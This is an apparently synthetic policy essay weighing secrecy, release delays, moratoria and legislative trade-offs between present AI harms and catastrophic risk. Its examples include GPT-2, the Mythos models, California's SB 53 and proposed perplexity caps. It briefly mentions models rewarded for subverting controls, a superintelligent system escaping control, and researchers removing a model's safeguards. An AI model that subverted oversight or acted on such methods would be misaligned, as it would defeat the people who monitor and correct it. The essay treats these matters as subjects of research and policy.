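Start-ups would find the delay harder to accept. Open models are already about four months behind the best closed ones, and a six-month delay would leave start-ups building on models about ten months behind. An American rule would also bind only American developers, so their customers could download a newer Chinese model instead, unless the Chinese government had delayed its release too.

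## Secrecy to prevent misuse and its cost to outside scrutiny

A developer may delay publishing a model's weights because criminals could use them. Companies and governments give the same reason for withholding test results, incident reports and details of their security. Some of this material is dangerous and some would only embarrass the company, but outsiders who haven't seen it can't easily tell which is which.

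### When publishing helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that whether to keep a finding secret depends on who would gain more from it:

net effect on security = harm defenders prevent because of the publication − harm attackers add because of it

As with open models, publication adds little risk if attackers would have got the same help anyway. It helps attackers most when they can apply a method but couldn't have invented it. Defenders gain little from publication if no good defence exists, or if putting one in place would be slow and expensive.

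Publishing a software flaw is usually better than keeping it secret once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix, which programmers can often write within weeks and send to users over the internet. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are different, because a vaccine may take years or never arrive. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Secrecy can therefore prevent ordinary fraud as well as catastrophes.

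The same reasoning gives little reason to hide evidence of bias. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a hiring tool marks down women, while the vendor, employers and applicants can all act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately leave the wider benefits of openness out of their calculation, so a publication that slightly helps attackers may still be worthwhile if it lets outsiders hold a company to account.

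Companies and governments have used the misuse argument to withhold four kinds of material:

- Models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Mythos series.
- Evaluation results, such as those of the classified federal test of hacking abilities.
- Incident reports, which SB 53 keeps out of public records.
- Security arrangements, which SB 53 lets developers redact from their published risk plans.

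### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model's weights, dataset and training code because it feared "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of these versions.

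| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model was probably not very dangerous, since its text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Secrecy also did little to stop capable imitators. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University published their own replication. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't prove the delay was pointless, because only weaker versions were public for most of the year, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

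People studying bias had to wait up to nine months for the full model, but in the meantime OpenAI shared it with four research organisations, including the University of Oregon, which was developing tests for bias. OpenAI also published large samples of text from all four versions. It admitted that its own checks for gender, racial and religious bias were not comprehensive.

The misuse argument was weaker for the training data, which OpenAI had collected from 8 million web pages linked from Reddit. Publishing the data would have made the model easier to copy, but it would also have let privacy researchers look for personal information. OpenAI released part of the dataset in May. In its November announcement, it mentioned the code and weights but not the rest of the data.

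### Who got Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A criminal with access to the model could have exploited such flaws before anyone repaired them.

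Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and more than 40 organisations it didn't name. In June, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries.

The defenders seem to have used their head start well. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that could not get it. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

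The number of exploited flaws did not change, so this doesn't mean that attacks fell by two thirds. If a firm disclosed 1,000 flaws before and 2,500 afterwards, and attackers exploited 14 each time, the share would fall from 1.4% to 0.56%. The result suggests that the additional disclosures didn't help attackers. Mosk couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes, but users who did would be safer from both everyday data theft and a catastrophic attack. In that respect, the restricted release probably served both aims.

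It is unclear how long the head start lasted. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a British government evaluation from 30 April in which another developer's model did about as well as Mythos on expert hacking tasks. But Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on an American test of writing working attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

Independent security researchers were among those left out. Many earn money by reporting flaws in companies' software. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They stayed in business, but the model changed which companies' software was worth searching. Whether the shift reduced their income matters for research on AI's effects on labour.

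European authorities also struggled to get access to the model. In April The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that they had almost no view of it, while Britain was already testing it. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank asked the EU to demand access because European banks could not otherwise test their defences against an attacker who had the model.

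Then, in June, US export controls cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, such as Cisco, kept access to the preview (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Later that month, the US government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use the newer Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). ENISA had to wait until September for access (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

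That same month, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Similar American organisations did get access. Fear of misuse poorly explains why either agency was excluded, since both work on defending against misuse. Export policy explains ENISA's case better, and Kelly reports fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

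Anthropic's agreements with its partners also contained confidentiality terms. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks, according to Gizmodo. In May Anthropic told partners that they could generally share their findings, and said that partners had asked for the confidentiality (The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026)). Details of an unrepaired flaw are dangerous to share, but a company's customers might reasonably want to know how many flaws it has already repaired, and disclosing that number would mainly embarrass the company.

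Bias researchers lost little by not having access to Mythos Preview, because employers couldn't buy it to rank job applicants either. Researchers can now test a closely related public model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Ranking CVs is unlikely to trigger those safeguards.

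*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview, the first time it had published one for a model it was not selling. A company can therefore withhold a model and still tell outsiders a good deal about it.

### California's confidential reports

According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, SB 53 exempts three kinds of documents from California's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and reports from protected whistleblowers. Journalists therefore can't obtain them through a records request.

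From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters points out that readers will not learn which models were involved. The attorney general will publish a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports, according to National Law Review.

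Preventing misuse justifies withholding only some of this information. A developer can give the date and a short, plain description of an incident without explaining how to repeat an attack, yet the exemption covers the whole report. Trade secrets are a commercial concern and often have nothing to do with misuse.

A better defence is that companies will be more candid if they don't expect press coverage of their reports. Confidential reporting works this way for near misses in aviation. But most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or enormous damage, and the public has a strong claim to know who was responsible for those.

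Anonymity is also hard to preserve when the law covers so few large developers. If the office reviewed only one incident in a year, it would have to describe that incident very vaguely or risk identifying the company. The first summary may omit the best-known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, because California decided that the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

The exemption barely affects bias researchers, since developers don't have to report discrimination under SB 53 anyway. It matters more for privacy. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and a patient died, other patients couldn't use a records request to get the developer's report and find out whether the agent had read their files. They would have to rely on data-breach laws. A labour group that wanted to know which companies' employees raise the most warnings would get totals that don't name the companies.

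### Redaction with reasons

Legislators could require developers to publish most of a report and let them remove only the dangerous parts. SB 53 takes this approach to the risk plans and release reports that developers must publish. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a developer to describe what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then check whether a passage redacted for "public safety" contained details useful to an attacker or only a poor test result.

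It is still unclear which justifications for removing information are sufficient. In a law-review note, Martinez gives the example of a document that contains another company's confidential information. The developer may claim that other laws require it to remove that information, but it is uncertain how much it must remove.

The same rule would suit incident reports. The state could publish the company's name, the date and the damage, and withhold the method of attack until other developers had fixed the weakness.

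Anthropic used a related technique for flaws that nobody had fixed yet. It published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code calculated from the text. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code to check whether the text has changed. A developer could do the same with an incident report to show that it had not softened its account later, though the hash wouldn't prove that the original was complete.

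Redaction helps with present harms only if the document covers them, which an SB 53 risk plan need not do.

### Access for regulators and researchers

Regulators can examine dangerous material without publishing it, but they need a right to see it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, European officials' access to Mythos depended on Anthropic and the American government, whereas OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its new models. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* raises doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer keeps off the European market. If the Act doesn't cover such a model, restricting its release could also limit official oversight.

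Confidential access helps address present harms only if the officials responsible for those harms get it. ENISA looks for cybersecurity problems and California's Office of Emergency Services deals with disasters, so neither is likely to check whether a model ranks male job applicants above female ones. An employment regulator could run that check with the same access, although for a public model it could buy an account instead.

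Vetted access for researchers has the same limitation. OpenAI's partners in 2019 included a team studying bias, but Anthropic's programmes for Mythos 5.2 are for cyberdefenders and life scientists. Opening these programmes to bias researchers would add little while Fable 5.2 is public. Records of how people use the models would be more valuable, because labour researchers could see which tasks employers are giving to AI. Those records contain private conversations, so researchers should work with them only in a secure facility.

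Vetting can affect privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. A researcher who has promised her interviewees that nobody else will see their answers might therefore be unable to analyse them with these models.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

Researchers can study a public model without special access, but doing so may break its terms of use. If a researcher creates hundreds of fictional applicants to test whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, the company might close her accounts or threaten to sue.

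*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two commitments to people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a commitment not to take legal action against research that follows established practices for disclosing security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a commitment not to close the researcher's account. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then decide that its critics were acting in bad faith.

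Of these compromises, a safe harbour would do the most for people studying present harms, because it doesn't depend on a company or agency choosing bias or privacy as a subject. It would also protect someone testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks. But it wouldn't give outsiders access to an unreleased model or a confidential incident report. To protect someone who sent fictional CVs to an employer's screening system, it would have to bind the vendors of hiring tools as well as the underlying models' developers.

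Disclosure rules should also differ by type of finding. A researcher who discovers how to remove a model's safeguards should tell the developer first and allow time for a fix, because immediate publication would help attackers. A researcher who finds that a hiring tool marks down women has much less reason to wait. The vendor may need a few days to check her method, but a long delay would leave more applicants unaware that they could challenge their rejections.

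## Bans, moratoria and agreed slowdowns

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, a dangerous model, from most people but went on to train stronger ones. Some campaigners want governments to stop certain activities altogether, either indefinitely (a ban) or for a time (a moratorium). In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies called for a slowdown. People focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risk both support some bans, but often on different things.

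### Stopping a use, an input or a capability

A use ban forbids people from using AI for certain purposes, however simple the model. San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition applies to city departments, including the police, but not to private shops. The EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and scraping facial images apply to both companies and public bodies. A school's chatbot ban covers its students. Officials usually rely on complaints and inspections, which work poorly if the use is hidden. A teacher often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote an essay, and people whose photos a company has scraped may never find out.

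A halt can cut off an input that AI developers need. For example, several American cities and counties have paused permits for new data centres. These pauses are easy to check because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide.

A capability halt bars developers from training models beyond a certain level. It affects few companies but is the hardest of the three to verify, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one.

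| | Use ban | Data-centre halt | Capability halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone who sells or uses AI for the banned purpose | Companies that want to build data centres | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What ends it | Usually a vote to repeal it | A fixed date or new planning rules | A date, a safety milestone or scientific agreement |
| How officials check it | Complaints and inspections | Planning and grid applications | Chip tracking, site inspections or tests of models |
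| Effect on present harms | Reduces harm from the banned use | May ease pressure on local power and water | Small, because existing products stay on sale |
| Effect on catastrophic risk | Small, unless the banned use is itself catastrophic | May slow the growth of training | May reduce it, if developers use the time well |

Banning a biased hiring tool would help the applicants it rejects but would not affect frontier training. Under a halt on developing more capable models, employers could keep using the tool because it runs on a model that already exists.

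A halt on new data centres may affect both kinds of harm, but a local one probably does little about catastrophic risk. If a state that would have hosted a tenth of the country's new computing capacity next year imposes a halt, and companies move four fifths of the blocked projects elsewhere, the country still gets 98% of the new capacity. People in other states get most of the noise and power demand from the blocked projects. A national halt would do more, although companies could still put newer chips in existing buildings. If computing power ran short, they might also cut free services before frontier training.

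### The 2023 pause letter

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

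The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that it wanted neither a ban on all AI research nor a halt to the use of existing systems.

The letter's first reference was "Stochastic Parrots", the paper about large language models that preceded Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The paper's four listed authors (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected on 31 March that the letter dealt with none of the harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. Their criticism is a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, though mostly as things that might happen.

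The critics agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and to be responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

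Stix and Maas propose that the two communities agree on a measure and set aside their reasons for it. That was difficult with the 2023 moratorium because Gebru and colleagues considered the reasons given for it harmful. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They did not argue that labs should keep training larger models, and they rejected the idea that society's only choice was how fast to pursue bigger experiments. Still, Roytburg and Miller go too far when they cite "broad support" for the moratorium as evidence of common ground between the two fields.

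Margaret Mitchell, one of the critics, also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have compared a rival's training run with it, and the major labs did not pause in any case.

### Who signed the superintelligence statement

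The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). This time, in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, it asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met or how anyone would check compliance.

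The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people have signed, 5,000 of them through a petition by Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses.

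Some of the people who called for a prohibition were worried about present harms. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising, and former Irish president Mary Robinson mentions human rights and inequality. The statement's introduction lists lost civil liberties and economic disempowerment alongside extinction.

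But the announcement names none of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors, and hardly anyone known mainly for research on algorithmic bias. The safety community had gained allies in politics, religion and entertainment, which is only weak evidence that it had moved closer to AI ethics researchers. Better evidence came in October 2023, when the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms. The 2025 statement, by contrast, concerned a technology that did not yet exist.

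The 2025 statement was vague enough to be signed both by people who wanted to stop frontier training immediately and by people who didn't want to stop anything yet, which probably helped it attract signatures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban "in the usual sense". Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, expected that no reasonable version of the proposal would substantially affect AI development over the next few years.

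The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5% supported unregulated development, but the other 95% may include people who were undecided or had other objections.

### What a verified halt would require

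The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that shows how such a prohibition might work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the prohibition worldwide, possibly for decades. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

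Inspectors would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors with continuous access to the facilities would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

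The thresholds are strict because developers keep learning to do more with less computing power. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had once required 81 times as many. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

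According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. A halt that used the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 might therefore have allowed them. The treaty's limit is a hundred times lower.

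Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, end America's technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. Because the treaty would preserve access to existing applications, the hiring tool could stay on the market throughout.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

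On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

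Amodei's immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators the access of employees, which doesn't slow anything by itself. For the slowdown, he wanted American companies to coordinate with the help of democratic governments, and those governments to negotiate with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three kinds of international agreement he proposed, from the easiest to the hardest:

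- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself.

The first is a use ban, like the EU's ban on social scoring, but meant to prevent a catastrophe. Use bans can therefore address either present harms or catastrophic risk, depending on which use governments prohibit. Compliance with this ban would be harder to check than with most use bans, because states hide their weapons programmes.

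Critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI's recent conduct also gave reason for doubt. In August it said it would slow work on its Astra model because of the danger of hacking, but it released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

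### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI then offered a more specific plan in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, dismissed this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because a limit that companies can raise whenever they judge their own safeguards sufficient may never constrain them.

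OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested how to measure capability. His measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 every time, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A model that gives the correct word a probability of 1/6 has a perplexity of 6. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability is a minimum perplexity. A minimum of 7 would allow the first model and forbid the second.

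Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure, since a company that finds a more efficient way to train a model can't hide how much better the model predicts text. A commenter from METR quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity much better than computing power alone for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

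On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That later stage of training teaches models to write code and solve problems but doesn't affect the pretraining measure. A lab could stop pretraining at the limit and then train only with reinforcement learning. This might even increase the danger if training rewards models for subverting controls, which Apollo Research is investigating in OpenAI's models.

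Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same held under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov's margin of error on the 52% runs from 35% to 75%, which gives a range of 16 to 34 months. The time could be even shorter, because labs under a cap would work harder on everything the cap didn't cover.

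The choice of measure hardly matters for present harms, because two models can both have a perplexity of 8 even if only one of them ranks men above women.

### Is an agreed slowdown legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than several executives posting similar opinions about a slowdown.

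A more effective slowdown would look more like an illegal agreement. Vague statements are fairly safe legally but bind nobody. If four companies set the same numerical limit, checked each other's compliance and delayed their products together, the agreement would be easy to prove, and they would have to defend its purpose. Kaplan describes OpenAI's plan as one that labs could adopt individually. Acting individually may help in court, but a company that does so can't be sure its rivals will follow.

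One remedy would be to exempt safety talks from antitrust law. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News.

An antitrust waiver could bring the two agendas into conflict. Gebru and colleagues objected in 2023 to the concentration of power in a few companies, and a waiver would let some of those companies decide together how fast everyone's AI improves. They might also use safety talks to keep prices up or exclude a smaller rival. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the waiver to named subjects, such as containment tests, and having an official attend the meetings. It could also limit the pace of AI development by law. Companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves to obey such a law, and American law generally lets competitors lobby for one together.

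### Rivals abroad and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. A national pause could therefore allow some time for safety work, but afterwards the leading developer might be one that American regulators couldn't inspect. Amodei replies that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible for a small slowdown but not for a long halt.

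Bans on specific uses of AI are harder to evade by going abroad. San Francisco's police can't relocate to avoid the city's facial recognition ban, and a European employer can't escape the AI Act by buying its software from an American vendor.

A capability halt also delays benefits. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to prevent 10,000 deaths a year. A one-year halt would mean those deaths were not prevented. If the feared catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a halt that reduced its probability by more than 0.01 percentage points would still save more lives than it lost, on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who take the catastrophe seriously think a halt is worth the delay. Their opponents can reply that a pause may only postpone the danger. If developers release the same model with the same safeguards a year later, the halt will have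 led to those deaths without reducing the risk.

How labs use a halt is therefore as important as its length, and the time could also help people whom AI already harms. The 2023 signatories wanted labs to spend it making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. A legislature could go further and let developers resume training only after they had tested their current models for bias as well as for dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have a strong commercial reason to run the matched-CV tests that most frontier laws leave out. But a dispute over hiring bias could delay a model that had passed every test for weapons and loss of control, and some supporters of the halt might decide that the extra condition would lose too many votes.

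## Competition for legislative time, staff and money

Nearly every AI measure uses up something scarce, such as public attention, committee time, concessions to opponents, staff or money. Legislators who attach a bias test to a halt on AI training, for example, may lose votes that the halt needs. Critics of the safety community say it takes these resources from people who work on present harms. To support that claim, they have to show both that work on catastrophic risk gained a resource and that work on present harms would otherwise have had it. The second is much harder to show, because one budget can grow while the other shrinks for unrelated reasons.

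### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments on whether such narratives draw public attention away from those harms. The 10,800 participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. They read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various AI risks worried them.

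Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but this did not crowd out their concern about present harms such as bias. Present harms worried participants much more to begin with.

Hoes probably wasn't hoping for this result, since she referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to that phrase but welcomes the finding. It argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Three experiments can't support a claim that general. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded more narrowly that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

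The experiments also let participants give every risk the highest score, whereas a committee has limited time to divide among bills. Suppose, hypothetically, that people rate their concern about bias at 4 out of 5, and a headline raises their concern about catastrophe from 2.5 to 3. Their concern about bias hasn't fallen, but a legislator who divided 100 hours between the two risks in proportion to these scores would now spend 57 hours on bias instead of 62. An experiment that asked people to divide a fixed budget would be a better test of competition.

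*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the finding as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Safety campaigners may have practical reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If safety groups adopt such messages, present harms will get more publicity, but a group could also use a story about lost jobs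 to win support for a law that only requires testing AI models for weapons risks.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument formally. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects on business and politics, and that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

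| Claimed effect of talking about existential risk | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose steeply, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation | They are prominent, but so were tobacco and energy executives in their own industries' debates |
| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies also respond publicly to present harms that damage their brands |
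| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047 |

One of the paper's seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning. The replies about causes are the most convincing. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but investors had just seen ChatGPT become enormously popular and hardly needed a warning about extinction to notice the technology.

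Later events have weakened the reply about politicians. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto, New York and Illinois followed, and the White House negotiated an accord on frontier models. Politicians now spend considerable time on advanced AI, which confirms part of the first premise, but the argument still needs evidence that they neglected present harms as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald (2023), who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while attention to existential risk rose, and that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding. This is good evidence against an outright loss, but these organisations may still have gained less than they otherwise would have. If a foundation doubles its AI budget and gives all the new money to safety, its ethics grantees keep their existing funding but get none of the increase. Whether they would otherwise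 have received that money depends on the donor, since someone who cares mainly about extinction might have spent it on pandemic preparedness instead of AI safety.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs may be real. Removing biased and toxic text from training data could reduce present harms but might do nothing to stop a superintelligent system from escaping control. A company with one data team would have to decide how much of that team's time to spend on filtering.

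### Thirty-five Californian laws in a month

Work on catastrophic risk does not seem to be taking up the time legislatures need to pass laws on present harms. Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, as Fisher Phillips noted, while only three states have frontier laws. California's output in September 2026 also shows little sign of a shortage of time. The table counts the groups of technology laws described in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

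| Subject | Laws Newsom signed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators and auditors | 2 | SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators |
| Children's online safety | 13 | SB 1119 requires companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits |
| Data centres' energy and water use | 7 | |
| Other AI laws | 13 | SB 947 forbids employers to leave firing and discipline to AI alone |

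The children's laws alone outnumber the country's state frontier laws by more than four to one. But a count gives a minor amendment the same weight as SB 53, and some of the children's laws are mainly about social media, such as AB 1709, which stops platforms from offering autoplay and personalised feeds to users under 16. The laws on evaluators and auditors could help with both kinds of harm, depending on whom the state certifies and what companies hire those people to check.

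California passed SB 53 in 2025 and still had time for this batch of bills a year later. Some bills on present harms failed, but one of them, which would have restricted the replacement of mental health workers with AI, failed because Newsom vetoed it, not because the legislature lacked time to pass it.

### The markup that Cruz cancelled

Committee time is scarcer in Congress. A bill normally needs a markup, a meeting where a committee amends it and votes on sending it to the full chamber. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had scheduled one on AI before the August 2026 recess. According to Stan, Cruz cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *Its the Final Countdown* described the choice as "Kids Online Safety vs. Frontier AI".

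The committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act and three bills on chatbots, young people's privacy when they use AI, and AI toys, all by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). So in this case a present harm displaced catastrophic risk, although the usual complaint is that catastrophic risk displaces present harms.

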